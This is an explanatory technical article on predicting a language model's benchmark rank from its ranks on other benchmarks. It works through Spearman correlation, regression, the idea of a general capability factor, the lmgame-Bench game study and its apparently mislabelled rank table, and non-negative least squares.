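# Predicting a language model's rank on one kind of benchmark from its ranks on others, and the case for a general capability factor

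## Benchmark rankings and why one might predict another

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use benchmarks to compare language models and rank them by score. Rankings from different benchmarks tend to be similar. For example, a model near the top in mathematics is usually near the top in coding. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a model's rank on one benchmark from its ranks on others. Some have also proposed that the rankings are similar because every benchmark partly measures a single general capability. Both ideas are plausible, but they are easy to overstate when a study compares only a few models.

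### Benchmarks, categories and the score matrix

Most benchmark scores are simple measures, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of matches it wins. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmark tests as a common measurement instrument that is useful to organisations short of time or expertise but cannot meet every aim of evaluation. Few people care about the particular questions in a benchmark. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, people who read that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly take the number as evidence of some hidden property, such as reasoning ability.

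A benchmark category is a group of benchmarks whose makers meant them to test the same kind of skill. Different people draw the boundaries between categories differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted its benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Two benchmarks in the same category can still rank the same models differently.

A score matrix is a table of benchmark scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and many of its cells are usually empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table. Merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with too few results left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. The gaps are not random, because scores are far more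 common for popular models on popular benchmarks than for obscure ones. Complete tables tend to cover a single family of tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), for example, assembled one with 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Even reported scores are imprecise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of one model under identical instructions can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5. Two models with close scores may therefore swap ranks for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

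### Reasons to predict a ranking

The plainest reason to predict one benchmark from others is to save money. Qwen3.5 was released with results on 40 language benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5 with 43. These published results are only a small part of the testing, since developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly on intermediate versions of a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Smola argues that much of this spending is redundant, because the models that score highest on college chemistry are mostly the ones that score highest on the high-school version. A developer could instead run a few benchmarks and estimate the rest. One experiment in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) simulates this by giving a predictor a model's scores on between 1 and 15 benchmarks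 and having it estimate the others.

Prediction can also help to interpret a new benchmark. Suppose somebody builds a test out of video games to measure planning. One kind of evidence about what it actually measures is how its ranking of models compares with the rankings from other benchmarks. If the games order models much as mathematics benchmarks do, and rather unlike language benchmarks, that is a reason to think the games draw on something mathematical. Psychologists who design tests have long reasoned this way. They expect two measures of the same ability to correlate well (convergent validity) and measures of different abilities to correlate less (discriminant validity). Both conditions matter equally, because a strong correlation with mathematics is little evidence of what a benchmark measures if it correlates just as strongly with everything else.

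If existing rankings closely predict how models will rank on a new benchmark, running it will seldom change anybody's view of which model is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be needed, because running it can reveal where a model fails or whether it saw the questions during training. When other rankings fail to predict a benchmark, the benchmark may measure a skill that the others miss, or its scores may be noisy, and the poor prediction alone is not enough to tell which.

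### Agreement, prediction and cause

All of these uses rely on the observation that rankings resemble one another, but that resemblance alone doesn't establish that one ranking predicts another or that a single underlying ability causes both. We measure agreement on models that have already taken both tests, whereas a prediction is for a new model that has taken only one. The claim about a single ability goes further, because it is an explanation of why the models differ.

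Two rankings can agree across existing models without one reliably predicting the other for a new model. If mathematics and coding rankings agree across every existing model, and a developer then trains a model almost entirely on mathematics, a prediction of that model's coding rank from its mathematics rank may be badly wrong. Prediction also does not require agreement, since two rankings in exactly reverse order would predict each other perfectly.

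Explaining why two benchmarks agree is harder still. The Stanford chapter describes a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular programming-tutorial site. Its scores are stable across runs, but the top models are those that had the site in their training data. Such a benchmark could agree with a second one drawn from the same site, and even predict rankings on it for new models, because the models had memorised text from the site. Weak agreement does not rule out a shared ability either, since two noisy tests of the same skill can produce rather different rankings.

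### Measuring agreement: Spearman's rank correlation

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of measurements move together. A value of 1 means they rise together perfectly, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The ordinary version, Pearson's correlation, measures how closely the data points fit a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever two benchmarks put the models in the same order, however unequal the gaps between their scores. Epoch AI prefers it for benchmarks because scores bunch up near the maximum as models improve, which turns a straight-line relationship between two benchmarks into a curve.

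When no two models tie, the calculation needs only the difference d between each model's two places. With n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For eight models, n × (n² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504, and 504 / 6 = 84, so the formula simplifies to 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 84. Here is an invented example.

| Model | Mathematics rank | Game rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
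| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| H | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 22/84, or about 0.74. Two randomly shuffled orders of eight would produce a sum of 84 on average, so the coefficient compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It ranges from 1 for identical orders, whose squares sum to 0, to −1 for exactly opposite orders, whose squares sum to 168.

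With only eight models, one model's poor result can change the coefficient substantially. If model A had come first in the games instead of fourth, pushing B, C and D down one place each, the sum would fall to 10 and the coefficient would rise to 0.88.

The invented figure is typical of real ones. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, although the method notes beneath the chart swap these two figures and give the number of benchmarks as 15. Either way, the category makes a modest difference, and rankings agree substantially even across categories.

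However, Epoch AI points out that this agreement depends heavily on which models are compared. One of its benchmarks covers systems from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test will put models so far apart in time in the same order. Benchmarks can disagree more about models released within a few months of one another. Some pairs of benchmarks in the comparison also share as few as five models, fewer than in the table above.

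### Predicting one ranking from another: regression

Regression finds a formula that estimates one quantity, here the target ranking, from one or more others, called predictors. The simplest kind of formula multiplies each predictor by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The usual method, least squares, chooses the weights and constant that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

For the eight invented models, least squares gives

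predicted game rank = 1.18 + 0.74 × mathematics rank.

The weight of 0.74 means that for each place down the mathematics ranking, the predicted game rank moves down about three-quarters of a place. With one predictor and no ties, this weight always equals the rank correlation. Model A, first in mathematics, has a predicted game rank of 1.92 and an actual rank of 4, so its residual (actual rank minus predicted rank) is 2.08. The prediction for Model F is closer, at 5.61 against an actual rank of 5, which gives a residual of −0.61.

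R-squared summarizes the residuals in one number by comparing the regression with a forecast that gives every model the average rank of 4.5. The squared errors add up to 19.1 for the regression and 42 for the average-rank forecast. R-squared is therefore 1 − 19.1/42, or about 0.54, so the mathematics ranking accounts for a little over half of the variation in the game ranking. A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean that the regression does no better than the average.

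When a formula uses several predictors, such as mathematics, coding and language ranks, each gets its own weight. This can reveal more than a list of correlations, because a benchmark that explains little alone may explain a good deal when combined with another. The extra weights also make it easier for the formula to overfit the particular models in the sample.

That freedom makes it important to know which models an R-squared was computed on. The 0.54 above measures how well the formula fits the eight models that produced it, not how well it would predict the result of a model that least squares never saw. Smola therefore splits the models in each score matrix in two, estimates the relations between benchmarks on one part, and computes R-squared only on the other. The held-out models stand in for new ones. R-squared on these models can fall below zero if the formula predicts worse than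 the plain average would. Only this held-out R-squared helps show whether prediction could save money on tests.

### The idea of a general factor

Correlations and regressions don't explain why rankings agree. The oldest explanation comes from research on people. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how well 33 boys at an English preparatory school could tell which of two tones was higher. He compared the results with the boys' class rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics. His main figures cover only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons, so that practice would not distort the comparison, and include a ranking of their musical talent. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, from 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between Classics and French. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual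 activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He added that such a large claim needed far more evidence than he had.

Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the tests in a set correlate positively. Language models show something similar across benchmarks, and this has prompted the same conjecture as it did in psychology, that there is a general factor behind the correlations. For language models, this general capability factor would be a single unobserved quantity that explains why models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. Epoch AI cites the agreement between rankings as its reason for building the Capabilities Index, a combined score designed to capture one such factor.

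Correlations between benchmark rankings cannot by themselves justify inferring a general capability factor. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two possible explanations, either two separate but related abilities or one general ability that affects performance on every test. Both can imply exactly the same correlations. Choosing between them requires a different kind of evidence, such as how other scores change when training improves one skill.

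In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, Hu and colleagues had 13 language models play six video games, including Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For eight of the models, they used rankings in categories such as mathematics, coding and language to predict the rankings in the games. The study involves agreement between rankings, prediction and cause, and its table of eight models is small enough to work through step by step.

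## Turning scores into rank vectors

A rank vector lists the ranks of a fixed set of models on one benchmark. To build one, a researcher chooses the models, sorts them by score and numbers them in order. With only eight models, small decisions in this process can change the result. Hu and colleagues don't explain several of these decisions in their game study, and the column headings in their published table of ranks appear to be wrong.

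### The models, benchmarks and games

Hu and colleagues do not say why they included only eight of their 13 models in the comparison with other benchmarks. Five of the eight are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer: OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode. The other three are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

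The comparison covers 20 benchmarks in seven categories. For most of them the paper cites public leaderboards, with access dates in May 2025.

| Category | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (full and text-only) |
| Physics | EMMA-Physics, PHYBench |
| Mathematics | MATH-500, AIME 2025, EMMA-Math, LiveBench-Math |
| Coding | BigCodeBench, Aider, LiveBench-Code |
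| Vision | VISTA, MMMU, Chatbot Arena (Vision) |
| Language | MultiChallenge, LiveBench-Language |
| Puzzles | EnigmaEval, NYT Connections |

The six games have different scoring rules. In Sokoban, a model scores one point for each box it pushes onto a target before it gets stuck. In Tetris, it scores one point per piece placed and ten per line cleared. In Super Mario Bros., the score is the distance Mario travels, and in Candy Crush it is the number of candies cleared in 50 moves. In 2048, a number-merging puzzle, the score is ten times the base-2 logarithm of the total value merged. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama, it is the number of correct actions before the fifth mistake.

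All eight models played both with and without a harness, software that describes the screen in text and keeps notes on earlier moves. Hu and colleagues do not state which scores they used for the game ranks, although the choice can change them. In Candy Crush, o3 ranks first with the harness and fourth without it. The table below gives the scores with the harness, with each model's rank in brackets. Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy together.

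| Model | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney | Super Mario Bros. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.0 (1) | 42.0 (1) | 128.0 (2) | 647.0 (1) | 16 (1.5) | 3,445.0 (1) |
| o1 | 2.3 (4.5) | 35.0 (2) | 128.9 (1) | 159.0 (5) | 16 (1.5) | 855.0 (8) |
| o4-mini | 5.3 (2) | 25.3 (3) | 120.6 (3) | 487.3 (2) | 4 (5) | 1,448.0 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 (3) | 23.3 (4) | 117.3 (4) | 416.3 (4) | 7 (3.5) | 1,498.3 (3) |
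| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 (4.5) | 16.3 (5) | 113.3 (5) | 484.0 (3) | 7 (3.5) | 1,418.7 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 (7) | 14.7 (6) | 108.2 (6) | 106.0 (8) | 2 (6) | 1,267.7 (7) |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 (7) | 14.0 (7) | 106.7 (7) | 147.3 (6) | 0 (7.5) | 2,047.3 (2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 (7) | 10.3 (8) | 106.0 (8) | 128.7 (7) | 0 (7.5) | 1,468.7 (4) |

### Direction, ties and missing scores

Rank 1 can mean either best or worst, since reversing every vector leaves the correlations unchanged. But reversing only some of them turns positive correlations negative, which would be a particular problem in the game study because its regression allows no negative weights. On a few benchmarks a low score is good, so those scores need to be sorted in the opposite order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include one that measures edit distance, roughly the number of corrections an answer needs.

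Ties are common in the games. Three of the eight models score 0 in Sokoban with the harness, and five do without it. The game is too hard to separate them, but each still needs a rank. The usual convention for Spearman's correlation gives the three models tied with the harness the average of places 6, 7 and 8, which is 7. Another convention gives them all the best of those places, 6. Hu and colleagues appear to follow the second. They define ranks as whole numbers, which rules out averages such as 4.5, and in their rank table two models share sixth place on EMMA-Math while the next is eighth. With ties, the shortcut formula for Spearman's correlation in the previous section is no longer exact, so the coefficient has to be calculated by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks.

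Other ranks in the table are based on very few runs. Most scores are averages over three runs, but Hu and colleagues mark o1 and o3 as single runs because of their cost, and every model played Ace Attorney only once. (The harnessed Sokoban scores of o1 and o3 must be exceptions, since the paper gives a spread for both.) In Super Mario Bros., o1 ranks last because its one run covered 855 units, less than the random-play average of 987. The models ranked 3 to 7 are within 231 units of one another, and the standard deviations of their runs range from 161 to 660, so a second set of runs could easily reorder them. Hu and colleagues left this game out of their main correlation analysis for that reason, though they still fitted a regression to its ranking.

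Missing scores are harder to handle than ties. A researcher can drop the model, drop the benchmark, estimate the score, or rank only the models that have one. Ranking only those models makes ranks hard to compare across benchmarks, since third of five is a weaker result than third of eight. The published rank table has all 160 cells filled, but Hu and colleagues excluded benchmarks with missing scores when they mapped the similarity between benchmarks, and they don't explain how any model without a score received a rank. Missing scores also affect the *LMGAME-BENCH* leaderboard, where Grok 4 is third overall without a score in Super Mario Bros. or Ace Attorney.

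### What ranks keep and lose

Ranks let us compare boxes pushed in Sokoban with distance travelled by Mario. They also don't depend on how a benchmark scales its scores. In the game 2048, o1's merged tiles totalled 7,580 and o3's totalled 7,120. A logarithmic scale turns these totals into 128.9 and 128.0, but o1 still ranks above o3.

Ranks also limit the influence of extreme scores. On the leaderboard, Grok 4 averages about 126 in Tetris, GPT-5 about 84 and o3 42. A regression on raw scores could depend heavily on Grok 4's result, but in a ranking Grok 4 is one place above GPT-5.

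Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between models, on games and exams alike. In Candy Crush, o4-mini is 3.3 candies ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 257.3 ahead of o1, but each gap counts as one place. The smaller gap may well be due to chance, because o4-mini's score had a standard deviation of 198 across its three runs.

A model's rank also depends on the other models in the comparison. Hu and colleagues named o1 one of the two best models in their study. On the later leaderboard it has the same scores but is fourth, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 were added. Adding or removing a model doesn't affect all rankings equally. Removing GPT-4o from the table above would move six models up a place in Super Mario Bros. but only one in Tetris, which would change the correlation between the two games.

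### Ranks against other transforms

Ranking is one of several ways to rescale scores before fitting a model. A common alternative is the logit, log(s / (100 − s)) for a percentage score s, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On the logit scale, the step from 89 to 99 is about six times as large as the step from 50 to 60. That seems reasonable, since going from 89 to 99 removes ten of every eleven errors. The probit transform, which is based on the normal curve, also stretches the ends of the scale, but the same ratio is about four.

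Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared these with a quantile transform while developing BenchPress, a method for filling gaps in a score matrix. The quantile transform divides a model's rank on a benchmark by n + 1, where n is the number of models scored on it. This puts rankings of different lengths on one scale, but third place among strong models is still not equivalent to third place among weak ones.

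They repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. With the same prediction method, the median error was 4.66 points for the quantile transform and about 4.62 for logit and probit. This 0.04-point difference is much smaller than the 1 to 3 points by which repeated runs of one model can vary. Discarding the gaps between scores therefore barely increased the error in this test.

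That is some support for using ranks, but the test was easier than the game study. To measure errors in points, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to convert predicted ranks back into scores, which restores the spacing between models on each benchmark. They also had 84 models, though not all of them on every benchmark. With only eight models, swapping two neighbours changes the ranking more.

### The fault in the published rank table

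The arXiv version of *LMGAME-BENCH* lists the eight models' ranks on all 20 benchmarks, and its caption defines 1 as best. By that definition, Llama 4 Maverick comes first on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and o3 comes last, which is hard to believe because o3 is first or joint first in five of the six games. Treating 8 as best does not solve the problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then lead AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ahead of all five reasoning models.

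The most likely explanation is that the column headings are in the wrong order. The paper's main text lists the eight models in a different order from the table, and using that order for the headings gives much more sensible results. This changes five of the eight headings.

| Printed heading | Probable model | GPQA | AIME 2025 | MultiChallenge | LiveBench-Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
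| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| o1 | Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| o3 | GPT-4o | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | o3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

With the new headings, the three models without extended reasoning are the bottom three on 17 of the 20 benchmarks and in every game except Super Mario Bros. The printed headings would put o1 and o3 among the bottom three on those 17 benchmarks.

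The paper's reported correlations also support the new headings. Hu and colleagues report that Ace Attorney correlates strongly with LiveBench-Language. Using the harnessed game scores, that correlation is 0.98 with the new headings and −0.67 with the printed ones. They also report a strong correlation between Sokoban and mathematics benchmarks. For LiveBench-Math, it is 0.90 with the new headings and −0.41 with the printed ones. They probably used the right labels in their calculations and introduced the mistake when they made the table.

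This is an inference from the numbers, and it leaves a discrepancy. On BigCodeBench the new headings put o3 seventh and o4-mini eighth, although o3 is first and o4-mini third on Aider, another coding benchmark. The BigCodeBench row may contain a separate error, or the models' ranks may really differ between the two benchmarks.

Recomputing the regression from the table as printed will give misleading weights. For instance, if LiveBench-Language were the only predictor of Ace Attorney, its weight would be zero, because the best-fitting weight is negative and weights can't be negative in this method. It would be safer to check the headings against the original leaderboards, or a later version of the table, before fitting anything.

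### From benchmarks to categories

The regression has one predictor per category, such as language or coding, but each category contains two to four benchmarks. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they combine or choose among them. Their definition refers to a model's rank on "a benchmark from category j", and their slides for the ICLR talk describe the inputs as ranks on other benchmarks. Both suggest that they picked one benchmark per category, though the paper does not rule out that they pooled several. If they did pick one, their main fit, which uses language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding, allows 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 different selections, and the paper does not identify which they used.

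The way benchmarks are combined changes the rank vectors. In the table above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks second in language on MultiChallenge and fourth on LiveBench-Language. Its average rank is 3, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's and o1's, so averaging creates a three-way tie that neither benchmark had. In coding, with the corrected headings, averaging the three ranks puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. Taking the median puts o3 first, because its ranks are 7, 1 and 2 and the median limits the effect of the doubtful 7 from BigCodeBench.

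Averaging also gives extra weight to near-duplicates. The full and text-only versions of Humanity's Last Exam rank the eight models identically, so the same ranking would count twice and make up half of the factual-knowledge average. Averaging scores before ranking the models would also mix different scales, since Chatbot Arena reports a rating while most of the other benchmarks report percentages.

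With only eight models, even benchmarks from different categories can produce identical rankings. LiveBench-Math, MMMU and the vision section of Chatbot Arena all put the models in the same order. If LiveBench-Math represented mathematics and MMMU represented vision, two of the regression's inputs would be identical, and the data could not determine how much weight to give each.

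## Regression with polynomial features and non-negative weights

A technical appendix to *LMGAME-BENCH* describes how to combine the categories' rank vectors into a predicted game ranking. The method expands the category ranks into polynomial features and fits a weight for each feature by least squares, without letting any category's weight fall below zero. The appendix's formula for the solution omits this constraint, which can change the fitted weights considerably.

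### From ranks to features

Polynomial features are the original predictors together with their squares, products and higher powers. Suppose the predictors are a model's ranks in knowledge (K), mathematics (M) and coding (C). A linear model uses four features: K, M, C and a constant 1, whose weight is the offset. A quadratic model uses ten:

1, K, M, C, K², M², C², KM, KC, MC.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks third on GPQA, fifth on AIME 2025 and fourth on the coding benchmark Aider. If those three benchmarks represented the categories, its features would be 1, 3, 5, 4, 9, 25, 16, 15, 12 and 20.

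The feature map, φ, turns a model's ranks into features. The design matrix, Φ, contains the features of all the models, with one row per model and one column per feature. The predictions for all the models are Φw, where w is the list of weights.

The number of features grows quickly. With n categories there are C(n + k − 1, k) different terms of degree k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these up from degree 0 to degree d gives C(n + d, d). A quadratic model with five categories has one constant, five linear terms and 15 squares and products, or 21 features in all.

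| Categories | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 120 |

Each feature adds a coefficient, and the game study has only eight language models. Even a linear regression on all seven categories would have as many coefficients as there are language models. Hu and colleagues fitted linear regressions with four and five categories, and quadratic regressions with three.

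### The objective and the constraint

The appendix defines the weights as the solution to

minimize ‖Φw − g‖² subject to wₖ ≥ 0 for all linear terms k,

where g is the list of actual game ranks and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared errors. Without the constraint, this is ordinary least squares. If the constraint covers every weight, it is non-negative least squares.

As printed, the constraint applies only to the linear terms, so the offset and the coefficients of the squares and products could be negative. But none of the published coefficients is negative, including the 28 in the quadratic fits that the printed constraint doesn't cover, so Hu and colleagues probably constrained all of them.

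Software for non-negative least squares can handle either version. Slawski and Hein (2012) point out in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* that adding a negated copy of every column turns any ordinary least-squares problem into a non-negative one. Adding a negated copy of just one column lets that column's weight take either sign, because the weight becomes the difference between two non-negative numbers.

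### An example with four models

Here are four invented models with their ranks in two categories and on the target, followed by the predictions from each method.

| Model | Category A | Category B | Target | Ordinary prediction | Non-negative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.9 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.7 |

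Ordinary least squares gives

predicted rank = 0.83 + 1.33 × A − 0.67 × B,

with an R-squared of 0.80. The negative weight may look odd, since B's rank correlation with the target is positive, at 0.4. But a weight in a regression describes what happens when one predictor changes and the others stay the same. The formula is equivalent to 0.83 + 0.67 × A + 0.67 × (A − B), so it predicts a worse result for a model that ranks lower in A than in B. Model Q is the only one that does, and its target rank is indeed worse than its rank in A.

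Non-negative least squares gives

predicted rank = 0.5 + 0.8 × A + 0 × B,

with an R-squared of 0.64. To see why B's weight is exactly zero, call that weight t and choose the best offset and weight for A at each value of t. The sum of squared errors is then

1.8 + 2.4t + 1.8t².

This curve is lowest at t = −0.67, where the error is 1.0. The weight t must be zero or above, and in that range the error rises as t increases, so the best permitted weight is zero, with an error of 1.8.

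The other coefficients have to change when B drops out. Deleting B's term from the ordinary formula and keeping the rest would give model S a predicted rank of 6.2, when there are only four ranks.

### How to recognise the best weights

With more predictors, drawing a curve for each weight is impractical, but there is a simple test of whether a set of weights is optimal. For each column of the design matrix, multiply every entry by that model's residual and add up the products. A positive total means that raising the column's weight slightly would reduce the error, and a negative total means that lowering it would. Dessole, Dell'Orto and Marcuzzi (2021), in *The Lawson-Hanson Algorithm with Deviation Maximization*, give the conditions, which are known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

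- if a weight is positive, its column's total must be zero;
- if a weight is zero, its column's total must be zero or negative.

Weights are optimal if and only if they meet both conditions. In the example, the residuals of the non-negative fit are −0.3, 0.9, −0.9 and 0.3. The total for the constant is their sum, which is zero. For category A it is 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × (−0.9) + 4 × 0.3, also zero. For category B it is 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.9 + 3 × (−0.9) + 4 × 0.3 = −1.2. Lowering B's weight below zero would improve the fit, but the constraint prevents it.

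### The Lawson–Hanson algorithm

The standard algorithm, which Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published in 1974, is also based on these conditions. According to *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* (Disser and Mosis, 2026), MATLAB and SciPy, a scientific library for Python, use it in their non-negative least-squares functions. It is an active-set method, which means it tracks which weights are at their limit of zero.

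1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Compute each column's total from the current residuals. If no column with a zero weight has a positive total, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the zero-weight column with the largest total and add it to the set of columns in use.
4. Run ordinary least squares on the columns in use. If all the new weights are positive, accept them and return to step 2.
5. If any new weight is zero or negative, move from the old weights towards the new ones only until the first weight reaches zero. Drop that column and repeat step 4.

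In the four-model example, subtracting the mean from every column removes the offset. The starting totals are 4 for category A and 2 for B, so A enters first. Fitting A alone gives it a weight of 0.8 and lowers B's total to −1.2, so the algorithm stops.

That run never reaches step 5. Suppose instead that B were already in use with a weight of 0.4, its best value on its own. A's total would be 2.4, so A would enter, and ordinary least squares on both columns would give weights of 1.33 for A and −0.67 for B. As the weights move from their old values towards these, B's weight reaches zero after 37.5% of the distance, when A's weight is 0.5. The algorithm would then drop B and refit A alone, which again gives 0.8.

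The error falls with each round, so the algorithm never returns to the same set of columns and eventually stops. However, Disser and Mosis constructed the first known family of problems on which the number of insertions grows exponentially. One of these problems has 22 columns, about as many as a quadratic model with five categories, and takes 1,035 insertions, which a computer can still do quickly.

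The columns in use are always linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so with eight models at most eight weights can be positive. Hu and colleagues' quadratic fit for Sokoban has ten positive coefficients, so it cannot be the direct output of one run of this algorithm. It probably isn't the exact optimum of a single fit either. If all ten weights were positive at the optimum, every column's total would be zero. With ten columns and eight models, that would normally mean a perfect fit, but the residual error in the table is sizeable. The coefficients could be averages over several choices of benchmarks, or an optimizer may have stopped early.

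### The closed form in the paper

The appendix says that the constrained problem has the closed-form solution

w* = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg,

where Φᵀ is the design matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. This is the solution to ordinary least squares. It comes from requiring the total for every column to be zero, or Φᵀ(g − Φw) = 0, and solving for w. The constraint plays no part in the derivation. In the four-model example the formula gives 0.83, 1.33 and −0.67, and the last of these is not allowed.

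The ordinary least-squares formula gives the right answer when all the weights it produces are non-negative. Otherwise there is no single formula, because the solution depends on which weights are zero. Once we know which ones are, we can apply the same formula to the remaining columns. The Lawson–Hanson algorithm is essentially an efficient way to find those columns.

A second problem is that the formula requires ΦᵀΦ to have an inverse, which is impossible with more weights than models. In the quadratic model with three categories, ΦᵀΦ is a 10 × 10 matrix, but at most eight of its columns are linearly independent, so infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. *Fast Construction of Efficient Cut Cell Quadratures* (2026), a paper on numerical integration, notes that ordinary least squares with enough unknowns produces the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Software that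 does this will return one set of weights even though the data do not determine a unique set.

Even in a smaller model, the inverse does not exist if two columns are identical, as they would be with LiveBench-Math for mathematics and MMMU for vision. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights would split the weight equally between them. The Lawson–Hanson algorithm would give it all to whichever column entered first, because once that column is fitted, the products of its entries with the residuals sum to zero, and the same is then true of the other column. Which column enters first may depend only on the order in which the categories are listed.

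### The case for and against the constraint

Hu and colleagues justify the constraint by saying that a fit in which "being worse in category j makes gaming performance better is counter-intuitive". A worse coding rank, for example, should not improve a model's predicted rank in Tetris. This is a reasonable assumption to make before looking at the data. With so few models, it can also be more reliable than the estimate it overrides. In the four-model example, the negative weight comes largely from one model. The constraint also makes the result easier to describe, because each category either adds to the prediction or has no effect.

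But coding can be positively related to Tetris and still get a negative weight once mathematics is also in the formula. In the example, B has a positive weight on its own and a negative weight alongside A. Psychologists call this kind of predictor a suppressor. A mathematics benchmark might present its questions as pictures, so that scores depend on both mathematics and vision, while a game played through text needs only mathematics. A negative weight on a vision benchmark would then improve the prediction by partly correcting for the effect of vision on the mathematics score, even though poor vision doesn't help a model play the game.

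Abilities can also trade off against each other. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to play a simplified Sokoban. Its score on the game rose from 11.3 to 24.2, but its score on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, fell from 25.0 to 17.5. This is only one small model, so the result is weak evidence about how the eight larger ones differ. Still, a regression with non-negative weights cannot represent a case like this, where improvement at a game came with a worse coding result.

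Under the non-negativity constraint, a weight of zero may mean that a category is unrelated to the game, that another category already contains the same information, or that the best weight would have been negative. The last is true of B, but a table showing only the weights 0.8 and 0 would hide this. Publishing the unconstrained weights as well would reveal the difference wherever the unconstrained solution is unique.

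### Why the constraint can reduce over-fitting

Regularisation discourages a regression from using large or numerous weights, so that it is less able to fit noise in the data. It usually adds a penalty to the squared error. The lasso's penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the researcher must choose its strength. Slawski and Hein show that requiring the weights to be non-negative can have a similar effect with no penalty and nothing to tune, provided the predictors correlate positively.

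Non-negative weights on strongly correlated predictors have to stay small because the terms can't cancel. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.98 and are each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Weights of 5 and −5 give predictions with a standard deviation of 1, because the two terms nearly cancel. Ordinary least squares may well produce weights like these by fitting small accidental differences between the predictors. Weights of 5 and 5 give predictions with a standard deviation of about 10, which is far too large if the target's standard deviation is 1.

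Slawski and Hein measure the protection with a constant, τ². For rescaled predictors, it is the smallest variance that predictions can have when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If all p predictors have the same correlation ρ with one another,

τ² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/p.

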